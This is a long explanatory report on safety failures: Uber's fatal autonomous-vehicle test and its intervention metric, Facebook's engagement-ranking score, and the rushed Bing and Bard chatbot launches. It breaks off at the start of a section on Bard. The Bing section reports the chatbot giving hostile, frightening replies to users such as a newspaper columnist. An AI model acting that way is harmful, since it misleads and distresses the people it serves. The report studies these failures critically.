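The NTSB found that Uber cut the number of operators per car from two to one in September and October 2017. Before that, one operator watched the road while the other logged events on a laptop. Uber told investigators that a new tablet had simplified the logging and that the change let it run more test cars. Accounts of mileage targets and a demonstration for the chief executive come from journalists, who relied on leaked documents and mostly unnamed employees. The NTSB's final report mentions neither.

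Uber measured its progress partly by miles per intervention, the average distance a car travelled before its operator took over. In 2017 it also measured miles between interventions that prevented possible harm and miles between "bad experiences" such as harsh braking, according to IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*. In one week of March 2017, operators took over every 0.8 miles, according to documents described by Morris (2017). A year later, Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, according to about 100 pages of company documents described in Wakabayshi's (2018) *Uber’s self-driving cars were struggling before Arizona crash*.

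Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, reported nearly 5,600 miles per intervention in California. The gap between Uber's and Waymo's figures is partly due to different counting methods. BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* pointed out that Uber's leaked figures included every kind of takeover, while Google's earlier reports had left out many thousands of routine ones.

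Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's new chief executive, had considered closing the self-driving unit. The Arizona team saw his planned visit in April 2018 as a critical chance to show progress and wanted to give him a ride without interventions, according to New York Times reporting quoted by Boing Boing (2018). *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) noted that Uber also planned to start a self-driving service in Arizona by December.

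According to employees and documents cited by Business Insider, Uber turned off emergency braking partly to impress Khosrowshahi on that ride. Uber told investigators it did so because immature software raises false alarms, which would cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. Both explanations can be true, since false alarms are a technical problem and would also spoil a demonstration. The published evidence doesn't show how much each reason mattered.

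Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars* reports that the change to one operator per car doubled the miles that two operators could cover and prompted a worried operator to email the head of the unit. Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager, also emailed top managers about frequent accidents, according to Sherman (2018) in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality*. Uber's records list 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode over the previous 18 months, including 33 in which another vehicle hit the Uber car.

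### False alarms, misses and the intervention count

A rule against needless braking makes the ride smoother. It also raises miles per intervention if operators tend to take over when a car brakes for no reason. But it delays the car's response to some real hazards.

In this invented example, a test fleet drives 10,000 miles and the software reports 1,010 emergencies, of which 1,000 are false alarms and 10 are real. Operators take over after half of all needless hard stops, and another 250 times for unrelated reasons. If the software waits one second before braking, 950 of the false alarms clear up. But in four of the ten real emergencies, the delay leaves the software too little time to prevent a crash, and only the operator can prevent it.

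| Rule | Operator in the four late emergencies | Needless hard stops | Interventions | Miles per intervention | Hazards nobody handles in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at once | Not needed | 1,000 | 750 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Wait one second | Takes over | 50 | 279 | 35.8 | 0 |
| Wait one second | Looks away | 50 | 275 | 36.4 | 4 |

Waiting nearly triples the metric. The most dangerous row also has the best score, because an operator who misses a hazard doesn't intervene. Judging progress by this number alone would be an example of Goodhart's law, even if nobody falsified a figure. Uber's separate count of interventions that prevented harm came closer to measuring danger, but it also depended on operators noticing the hazard.

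A good safety argument for waiting is that cars that brake unexpectedly can get hit from behind. Rear-end crashes made up 25 of Uber's 37 earlier incidents, although the NTSB did not report how many followed a needless stop. If one needless stop in 500 caused such a crash, braking at once would cause two crashes in the example, and waiting would cause an average of 0.1. Waiting would be the safer rule with an attentive operator. Uber's design was therefore defensible only if the operator was reliably watching the road.

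Regulators can create the same incentive. California requires developers to report each year how often their software disengages. Critics cited by the NTSB argued that a developer could improve its figures by making the software less ready to hand over control. A more careful developer, whose software keeps driving only when several safeguards are working, would look worse.

### Operator, company and state

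The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards it for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators she had been using Uber's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed she hadn't touched it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the software.

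It also concluded that Uber should have expected inattention. People are poor at supervising automation, and they get worse as failures become rarer. At an average of 30 mph, an operator who steps in every 0.8 miles does so about every minute and a half, while one who steps in every 13 miles does so every 26 minutes. On the night of the crash, the operator had last taken control 19 minutes earlier, and she had already completed the same loop 73 times in self-driving mode. Her job was becoming harder as Uber's metric improved, and during that period Uber removed the colleague beside her. Fortune (2019) noted that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

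Uber had a camera pointed at each operator but seldom reviewed the video unless somebody reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's video before the crash. She had earned a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* lists the award criteria as professionalism, collaboration, and initiative or ownership, none of which directly measured attention to the road.

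The self-driving unit had a technical team for system safety, but no separate division for the safety of its road tests and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no background in safety management, so the person running the test fleet also had to judge whether the tests were too dangerous. Some of Uber's written rules were decoupled from practice. For example, it had a drug-testing policy but never tested this operator, even after the crash.

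The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to counter their inattention as contributing causes, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. The other factors it cited were that Herzberg, whose judgement may have been impaired by methamphetamine, had crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona's transport department had supervised testing too little. The state required no application from a company that kept a person in the car, and in late 2019 another developer could still have tested there exactly as Uber had.

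The order of that list is open to reasonable disagreement. In 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down*, the commentator Brad Templeton agreed with Uber insiders that the main failure was in supervising the car, since every prototype makes mistakes. But he held managers responsible for letting a negligent person supervise it alone. This seems right, because one distracted employee explains this crash, but 18 earlier phone violations suggest a risk across the fleet.

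The operator bore much more legal responsibility than Uber. Prosecutors brought no criminal charges against the company, which quickly settled with Herzberg's family (Streetsblog SF, 2019). The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all road testing after the crash. Khosrowshahi later told employees that "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider. The company also acknowledged underestimating how hard the operators' task was, Streetsblog USA reported.

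Uber resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. When the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds, a new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber set up a safety department independent of the development and testing teams, and any employee could now ask for a halt to testing. Its internal audit recommended changing operators' performance metrics to reward safety and attentiveness.

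After the crash, Uber's engineers removed action suppression and let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. They changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and to allow for pedestrians who cross anywhere. They also moved Uber's radars to another frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* records that Uber had planned some technical and operational changes before the crash, but does not specify which.

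When Uber replayed the crash data through its September 2018 software, the car began to brake more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Its engineers knew this crash well by then, so the replay is weak evidence of how the software would handle hazards they had not studied. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the one-second wait. That result applied to speeds up to 25 mph, where a car has more time to identify an object before it must brake hard. Uber had eased the conflict between false alarms and misses partly by testing at lower speeds and under tighter limits.

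### The safety case as a condition of release

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks one overall claim into narrower claims, each supported by evidence. In July 2019, Uber published a framework for a safety case whose overall claim was that its self-driving vehicles were acceptably safe to operate on public roads. The narrower claims covered matters such as competent normal driving and safe responses to faults. The framework did not include the full evidence, so outsiders could not check whether Uber had met its own standard.

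A safety case written before the Tempe crash would have needed to claim that a single operator would reliably catch the hazards the software left to them. Uber could have tested that claim with its in-car video, and the phone violations it had already found were evidence against the claim. Miles per intervention would have been poor evidence, for the reasons in the table. A safety case makes a poorly supported claim easier to spot, but the developer writes it, and staff with a launch date may look mainly for evidence that supports release. It therefore works as a review gate only if an independent reader can reject it.

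The NTSB described a standard for safety cases, UL 4600, that was then close to approval. It was meant for finished driverless vehicles and offered little guidance on testing prototypes. Pennsylvania dealt with testing more directly. In its July 2018 guidance, the state asked developers for a plan to manage risk, and for a second person or extra operator training at speeds above 25 mph. Applying was voluntary, but all six companies testing there applied, and the state asked each for more information before granting a permit.

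Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another developer, in December 2020. Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, after declaring its safety case for the route complete. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, though Aurora maintained that the truck didn't need one.

Waymo reviews new software against a set of safety criteria before release and publishes comparisons with human drivers. It reported about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries over 127 million driverless miles to September 2025. This is much stronger evidence than an intervention count, because it measures harm. It is still weak evidence about deaths, since American drivers are involved in little more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A good average can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025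 Waymo announced a software recall after its cars had repeatedly passed stopped school buses.

In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Federal regulators opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street beside a school, which depends on its speed before the child appeared.

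## Facebook's engagement metric and its integrity teams

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked the News Feed, the personalised list of posts on which its users spent most of their time. It wanted to increase "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, which it measured with a points score. Over the next three years, Facebook's integrity staff, whose job was to reduce harm on the platform, found that the score rewarded angry and false posts as well as friendly ones, and they proposed changes. The company adopted some, delayed others and refused to launch at least one of them widely if doing so would reduce MSI.

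Most of the evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. They include memos, test results and staff comments. They show a good deal about what particular employees thought, but seldom contain the whole discussion behind a decision.

### How the score worked

Facebook had two reasons for the change. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said publicly that watching videos passively was worse for people's well-being than contact with friends and family. He expected the time people spent on Facebook to fall. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that staff also worried that comments, likes and reshares had declined throughout 2017 and that users might eventually leave. The two reasons were compatible because, as an employee said in a training video, people would probably leave an app that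 was bad for them.

The News Feed team chose the new target in November 2017 and had little more than a month to decide how much weight to give each kind of interaction. Staff surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful, according to Metz in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. They also studied experiments that gave some posts extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts the recipients would write. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting. Many survey respondents cared little about having their posts reshared, but even a reshare with no added text counted five times as much as a like.

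| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

Facebook counted a comment as significant if it contained at least five different words or symbols. It then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

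Zuckerberg changed the goal of Facebook's product managers from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family, and Facebook measured their success with a metric called meaningful social interactions (MSI). The ranking software predicted how each viewer would respond to a post and moved posts with a high expected MSI score up the feed. A mistake in the metric's weights would distort both how staff judged their work and how the software ranked posts. Chatbot developers later had the same problem with user ratings.

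The change mostly worked by the company's own measures. Tests in August 2018 found that it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook daily. A research note from November 2019 also credited it with higher revenue. Hagey and Horwitz report that time on the platform fell, but according to the 2019 note, time spent looking at the News Feed increased.

### An angry post above a useful one

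In this invented example, two posts appear in a town's Facebook group, and 1,000 members see each one. One post lists the pharmacies open over a holiday weekend. The other accuses the town council of lying about a new road.

| Interaction | Points each | Pharmacy list | Points | Accusation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 1 | 200 | 200 | 40 | 40 |
| "Love" reactions | 5 | 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
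| "Angry" reactions | 5 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 300 |
| Reshares without text | 5 | 5 | 25 | 20 | 100 |
| Significant comments | 30 | 4 | 120 | 50 | 1,500 |
| Total | | 219 | 395 | 170 | 1,940 |

The pharmacy list gets more responses, but the accusation gets nearly five times as many points. Both posts are in the same group, so the multiplier for closeness doesn't change their order. If the software predicted these responses correctly and nothing else affected the ranking, it would put the accusation first.

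About three-quarters of the accusation's points come from comments, and a comment calling the author a liar counts as much as one thanking them. Even if angry reactions counted for nothing, the accusation would still have 1,640 points. The accusation may also be true, and the residents may need to argue about it. The score measures only how much people respond, so it can't show whether the argument does them any good.

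When Facebook's systems judged a post harmful, they could "demote" it, for example by halving its score. Halving would leave the accusation with 970 points, still more than twice the pharmacy list's total. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook had the same problem on a much larger scale. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts reached a billion. Even after its score was halved, a billion-point post still had enough points to reach the top of somebody's feed.

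### What staff found

An early complaint came in autumn 2018 from Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, who told Facebook that its new ranking favoured divisive material. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are "guilty of saying", which had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, so Peretti had an interest in how the ranking worked. But that November a Facebook researcher found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other publishers.

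In April 2019, two researchers reported what European political parties had told Facebook. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had increased the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 per cent. Spanish parties said they felt trapped in negative campaigning. Politicians have a motive to blame an algorithm for their own attacks, and the researchers had no comparison group without MSI. Still, Facebook heard similar complaints from parties in Taiwan and India. Nieman Lab (2021) cited an outside report from 2019 that found the change had pushed up articles about abortion, religion and guns.

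Staff also found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshares, and that angry reactions were much more frequent on false health claims and low-quality political news. These are correlations, and an angry reaction to a false post may come from somebody who knows it is false. Until September 2020, however, an angry reaction raised a post's score by the same amount whether it came from a critic or a supporter of the post.

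### Which changes Facebook adopted

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed reducing the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original author. Integrity staff later concentrated on downstream MSI, a part of the formula that ranked a post higher if the software predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. A post could therefore rank higher because of arguments among people who had never heard of its author.

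In early tests, weakening this boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content. Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020 and was also making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then presented Zuckerberg with a plan to go further. She wrote in April 2020 that he was open to testing it but did not think the company could "go broad". She added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

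In 2017, Facebook gave each reaction emoji five times the weight of a like, although one employee suspected that favouring controversial posts would let in more spam and abuse. It cut the weight to four likes in 2018. In 2019, staff proposed counting the angry reaction as no more than a like, or not at all, but Facebook at the last minute dropped a plan to apply such measures worldwide. An employee later attributed this decision to caution about treating some emotions as better than others. The published account gives no indication that fear of losing engagement was the deciding factor.

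In September 2020 Facebook set the angry reaction's weight to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and were as active as before.

| Change | What Facebook decided | Reported effect on harm | Reported effect on engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demote posts with a disproportionate share of angry reactions | Introduced in April 2019 | Not known | Not known |
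| Weaken downstream MSI for civic and health posts | Adopted in spring 2020 | Less false content in early tests | No figure published |
| Weaken downstream MSI more widely | Zuckerberg allowed tests but no launch with a material loss of MSI | No figure published | No figure published |
| Stop counting angry reactions | Not adopted in 2019; adopted in September 2020 | Less misinformation and graphic violence | No change in activity |
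| Cap the weight of live video at 60, when it had gone as high as 600 | Adopted as an emergency measure after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021 | Not known | Not known |

The gaps in the last column make Zuckerberg's decision hard to judge. Refusing the wider change looks hard to justify if it would have reduced MSI by 0.1 per cent, but with a 10 per cent reduction many users would have noticed a quieter feed. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely users were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that the drawbacks of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits for sensitive subjects such as politics.

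### The unequal burden of proof

According to Stepanov's memo, a change that reduced harm had to cause little or no loss on the main metric. The published documents mention no matching requirement for teams to show that growth features did little harm, though Facebook may have had checks that the documents don't cover. But in several known cases, including live video and the reaction emojis, it gave a heavy weight to something it wanted people to use and reduced the weight after harm appeared. Backstrom described a similar sequence when he said that people will exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook had an integrity team to track down the problems and reduce them.

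The order matters because it can reverse a decision about the same product. Suppose a boost for reshares raises MSI by 1 per cent and views of false posts by 5 per cent. A growth team that proposes the boost can report a gain on the main metric, but an integrity team that later wants to remove it has to report a loss. If managers think 1 per cent matters, they will approve the boost and then refuse to remove it, although both decisions compare the same two feeds.

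Ten such boosts would together raise MSI by about 10 per cent and views of false posts by about 63 per cent. An integrity team that tried to reverse any one of them would still fail the test. A rule that a guardrail metric for false posts must not get worse while a team improves MSI could have stopped the first boost.

Integrity staff also faced the usual difficulty of measuring harm in an A/B test. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* quotes an internal memo in which staff said they had no model that captured even a majority of harms, particularly in sensitive areas. A test would therefore record almost all the comments and reshares a proposal lost but miss much of the harm it prevented.

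Facebook acted faster when MSI hurt a metric it already valued. In April 2018, three months after the launch, staff found that relying on MSI was reducing daily Android users in India. By the end of September, the company had identified 11 countries where it used a mixture of MSI and more video. By contrast, the angry reaction kept a positive weight for more than a year after staff first proposed setting it to zero. The comparison is imperfect, because adding video raises fewer objections than deciding which emotions to discourage.

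There are good reasons to require strong evidence before a company reduces the reach of lawful posts. Software that detects falsehood or abuse makes mistakes that silence people. One employee pointed out that posts that make people angry might be essential to protest movements against corrupt governments. Republican politicians complained to Facebook executives in June 2018 about the changes to the feed, and Brad Parscale, who had run Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, called "healthy" a cover word for reducing conservative content. But a boost for reshares also changes whose posts people see, so the case for caution applies to adding the boost as well as to removing it.

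### Meta's defence

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has defended the purpose of the 2018 change and the care taken in making it. A spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already counted likes, comments and shares. She said substantial research had gone into it and Facebook had run three tests on some of its users before the launch. Ethan Zuckerman, who studies media and social change at the University of Massachusetts, thought a change on this scale needed thousands of different tests.

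Zuckerberg's stated concern for well-being was probably at least partly sincere. He publicly predicted that some of Facebook's engagement figures would fall, and staff found that people did consider posts from close friends more meaningful. In The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020), Eli Pariser, who had talked to Facebook officials about polarisation, described the company's soul-searching after 2016 as sincere. The documents on falling engagement show that the company had a second motive, but this is not evidence that the concern for well-being was insincere.

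Selective quotation is a risk with any leaked collection. Gizmodo, which published many of the documents, called them "unfiltered, if fragmented". A worried comment under a memo may be one employee's view, and readers usually can't see the replies. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* accused The Washington Post of misinforming readers about the emoji weights and of leaving important information until late in its article. In its version, engineers had to work out what some new signals meant. That fits the early decisions well but fits 2019 less well, since by then Facebook's own data scientists had linked angry reactions to misinformation.

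Facebook argued in an internal memo that political division in the United States had been growing for decades before social media existed, and that it had fallen in some countries where social media use is high. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that Facebook is the main cause of polarisation. Integrity staff mostly made a narrower claim, that the formula gave false and hostile posts more reach, and they had better evidence for it. When Facebook changed the weights, users saw less misinformation. The effect of those posts on people's politics is much harder to establish.

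Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, have argued that a feed without ranking would contain more harmful material, because ranking also filters out bad content. Media Matters, a critic of the company, disputes how well the filter works. A company can keep the filter while changing the ranking weights, and most of the integrity proposals involved doing so.

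Meta also spent heavily on safety. It hired 40,000 content moderators, became the world's largest funder of outside fact-checkers and put $280 million into an independent Oversight Board for difficult decisions about speech, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. Kissane quotes an internal estimate that Facebook was nevertheless deleting less than 5 per cent of the hate speech on its platform. That figure may understate what the spending achieved, because a company can also reduce a post's harm by demoting it so that fewer people see it. But moderators who remove harmful posts one at a time have a harder job when the ranking system rewards people for writing more of them.

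### The 2026 trials and settlement

American states have since sued Meta over its treatment of children and teenagers on Facebook and Instagram. The cases concern features such as notifications and recommendations, and none has produced a ruling on the 2018 formula. But they have made more internal documents public, and in New Mexico a jury and a judge tested the state's claims against Meta's evidence.

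On 24 March 2026, the New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million in total. A second phase, without a jury, examined whether Meta had created a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a public right. Before that phase began, Meta warned that it might stop serving the state if it had to follow impractical orders (DRG News, 2026).

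Judge Bryan Biedscheid of the First Judicial District Court ruled for the state on 6 August. In *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), he found that Meta designed features to maximise engagement and that these features "were and are harmful to teenagers". He also found that Meta's platforms were a substantial cause of a mental health crisis among young people in New Mexico.

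The evidence included Meta's own presentations. A diagram in one from May 2020 showed fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions and then to less time spent. In another, from June 2023, Meta acknowledged that the ranking of posts for teenagers was "especially driven by engagement terms". Arvind Narayanan, an expert on recommendation algorithms, testified that, in his opinion, Meta commonly relied on very short experiments and could instead measure value over a longer period.

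Meta's experts testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health problems. Judge Biedscheid considered their approach too restrictive and preferred witnesses who had weighed all the evidence together. One of them, Zachary Ward, estimated that one in ten New Mexico children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. Ward used a 2023 survey and adjusted for the other influences it recorded, but such a survey can't easily rule out that unhappiness leads teenagers to use social media more. His estimate also covers all platforms, not only Meta's. The judge also heard about studies that followed people over time and experiments in which people gave up social media.

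In his ruling, Biedscheid found in Meta's favor that its services were valuable to many people, that other companies shared responsibility and that Meta had improved its protections for teenagers during the case. But he ordered it to pay $567 million into a fund, mostly for treatment, and to limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram. Meta must also hide "like" counts from these users by default and stop sending them most notifications at night and during school hours.

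The judge refused to order any change to the algorithms. He wrote that the state's requests were "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable" and would probably violate constitutional protection for speech and Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. Meta said it disagreed with the ruling, would appeal, and remained confident in its record of protecting teenagers (Maruf, 2026, *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567 million*).

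A larger case began that month in a federal court in Oakland, California. The states alleged that Meta had deliberately designed features to addict children and hidden this from the public. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified that the company consistently put profit before safety. Mosseri had begun to defend Meta's record when, on 26 August, the two sides announced a settlement, which ended the trial before the jury could rule on the states' allegations.

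The Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) reported that Meta had settled with 47 states for $17 billion, about one month of its 2025 revenue. Later that day, ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reported up to $18 billion and 48 states. Meta agreed to a daily time limit for children, pauses during use, age checks, and limits on "like" counts and on notifications during school hours. It also agreed to controls on harmful material about eating disorders and self-harm. None of the reported terms specifies how much engagement Meta must give up when changing its ranking would reduce harm.

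## Internal safety reviews of the Bing and Bard chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following April it had an estimated 100 million monthly users. Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to some users on 21 March. Both companies employed people to assess the risks of such products before release. Insiders said that Microsoft had already tested an unreleased OpenAI model on the public in India without the approval of a joint safety board, and that a Google director had removed a recommendation against release from a report on Bard.

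Most of the evidence comes from current and former employees, many of them unnamed, and from the companies' replies to reporters. One former OpenAI employee has also described the India test under oath.

### What the rules required

Microsoft described its safety review rules in an October 2023 paper for the UK AI Safety Summit. The most capable models, known as frontier models, went through two reviews. The Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI ran together, did the first. The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed the board's review before its first release or first use in a product. Staff had to submit a detailed record of how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks. Microsoft said the board's procedures dated from 2021 and that GPT-4 was among the models that had gone through them.

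Microsoft carried out the second review alone, and it covered the product rather than the model. A product can add protections, such as filters that block harmful answers. It can also add dangers, since an invented fact does more damage in a search result than in a poem. A council chaired by Microsoft's president and its chief technology officer dealt with the hardest questions.

Microsoft wrote this paper after the Bing launch, so it is better evidence of the official procedure than of what staff did in 2022. Five current and former employees said that Microsoft did not consistently enforce or follow its guidelines, according to a New York Times article reprinted by Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Outsiders knew little about the joint board's powers. In August 2024, two members of Congress wrote to OpenAI to ask what the capability threshold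 was, who could veto a release and when somebody could overrule the veto (Warren and Trahan, 2024).

Google had published AI Principles, and its Responsible Innovation group, led by Jen Gennai, had the job of upholding them. But two employees said ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, according to Bloomberg reporting in Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Reviews were mandatory for research papers, for Google Cloud's products and customer deals, and for AI research in sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. Google also scored products in several categories to judge whether they were ready for the public.

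A voluntary review is more like advice than a required approval. Google could still be very cautious. In 2020 it judged Meena, an earlier chatbot similar to Bard, too risky to release, according to three people who knew about the process. One former employee said that before ChatGPT appeared, even Google engineers had trouble getting access to the company's most advanced models.

### GPT-4 in India

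Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024, made the India test widely known. In a New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald in June 2024, he said Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022. Some OpenAI employees believed this version contained GPT-4, then unreleased. Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft did not get the Deployment Safety Board's approval first. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the new version more widely.

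Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, disputed this, saying the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. That is hard to reconcile with the paper Microsoft had written eight months earlier, according to which the joint board's procedures dated from 2021 and covered GPT-4. The board may have changed its name or membership in between.

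Microsoft then reversed its position. In their August 2024 letter, Warren and Trahan cited its admission that it had used an early version of GPT-4 in India before safety approval. The letter shows that Microsoft made this admission at least 20 months before a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026, although Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, reported that it came after the investigation. Part of the confusion may come from Microsoft's February 2023 statement to Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. That statement could be true of the first trials but leave out what happened in 2022.

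OpenAI's board of directors, which was separate from the safety reviewers' board, also found out late. An independent director heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Windows Central. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had attended that meeting. According to Madhyamam's summary of the New Yorker article, the director was Tasha McCauley, and OpenAI had reportedly advised Microsoft against the test. If so, some people at OpenAI knew enough to object to the test before the directors knew about it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, described the incident as "kind of completely ignored".

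At the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, former OpenAI employee Rosie Campbell testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model itself had been a huge risk, but she said OpenAI needed to set strong precedents while the stakes were low, so that people would reliably follow the process when models became more powerful. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company.

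KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Musk had accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its founding purpose to make money, so the verdict does not settle who approved what in India.

The safety board could have approved a small trial, so the test can't be defended merely on the ground that such a trial produces the information the board needs. Microsoft later said that reviewers cleared the 2023 release. That may be correct, in which case it was the Indian users who used the model without the agreed protection. The direct harm may have been slight, as Campbell thought. The larger harm is that staff who see a company skip a review without consequences have less reason to delay their own work for the next review.

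### Bing's hostile replies

Within days of the February launch, the new Bing gave replies that frightened users. In a conversation with Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at The New York Times, it called itself Sydney, a code name Microsoft had given the chatbot years before. Mollman (2023), in *You are irrelevant and doomed*, reported that Sydney had rattled users months earlier. One of them, in India, had complained in November 2022.

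Microsoft had tested the product before release. It said it red-teamed the model extensively with OpenAI, then ran numerous rounds on Bing itself, including with testers who behaved like ordinary users instead of attackers. The testing did not prevent Bing's hostile replies, which supports the argument that some faults only appear in use. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi making this argument: "You can’t build the perfect product in a lab."

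The complaint from India weakens that defence. Microsoft was already testing the chatbot in public, and a user had reported behaviour similar to what later made the front page. A public test helps only if someone reads what users report and has the authority to delay the next stage, though a single complaint is easy to overlook among the thousands a company may receive about a search engine. Microsoft eventually limited the number of exchanges in a session to stop long conversations from drifting, a simple fix it could have tried before the launch.

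OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about the risks of rushing a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. OpenAI was a supplier and partner, and Microsoft made the release decision.

### The end of Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Meanwhile, Microsoft was breaking up one of its largest ethics teams, Ethics and Society, which trained product leaders and advised them on design. In October 2022, the company moved most of the team's members to other groups, according to four people familiar with the team. The few who remained joined daily meetings with the Bing team as it hurried towards launch. In December, an executive, John Montgomery, assured the remaining members by email that their work was vital and that more teams would need their help.

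After the launch, team members recorded remaining concerns that users might depend on the chatbot too much, believe its mistakes, or take it for a person because it used "I" and emojis. Microsoft laid off the team in mid-March. That month Sam Schillace, a technology executive, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later.

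Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. Her office, which wrote the rules, also remained. The layoffs could not have affected the February launch, but the October reorganisation could have, because it left fewer people to decide how general rules applied to a particular product during its last months of development.

Three people involved said that ethics experts working on the chatbot could not find out what data OpenAI had used to train its models. Crampton said that key people had access to the training data. Both statements could be true if the key people did not include those experts.

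### The objections to Bard

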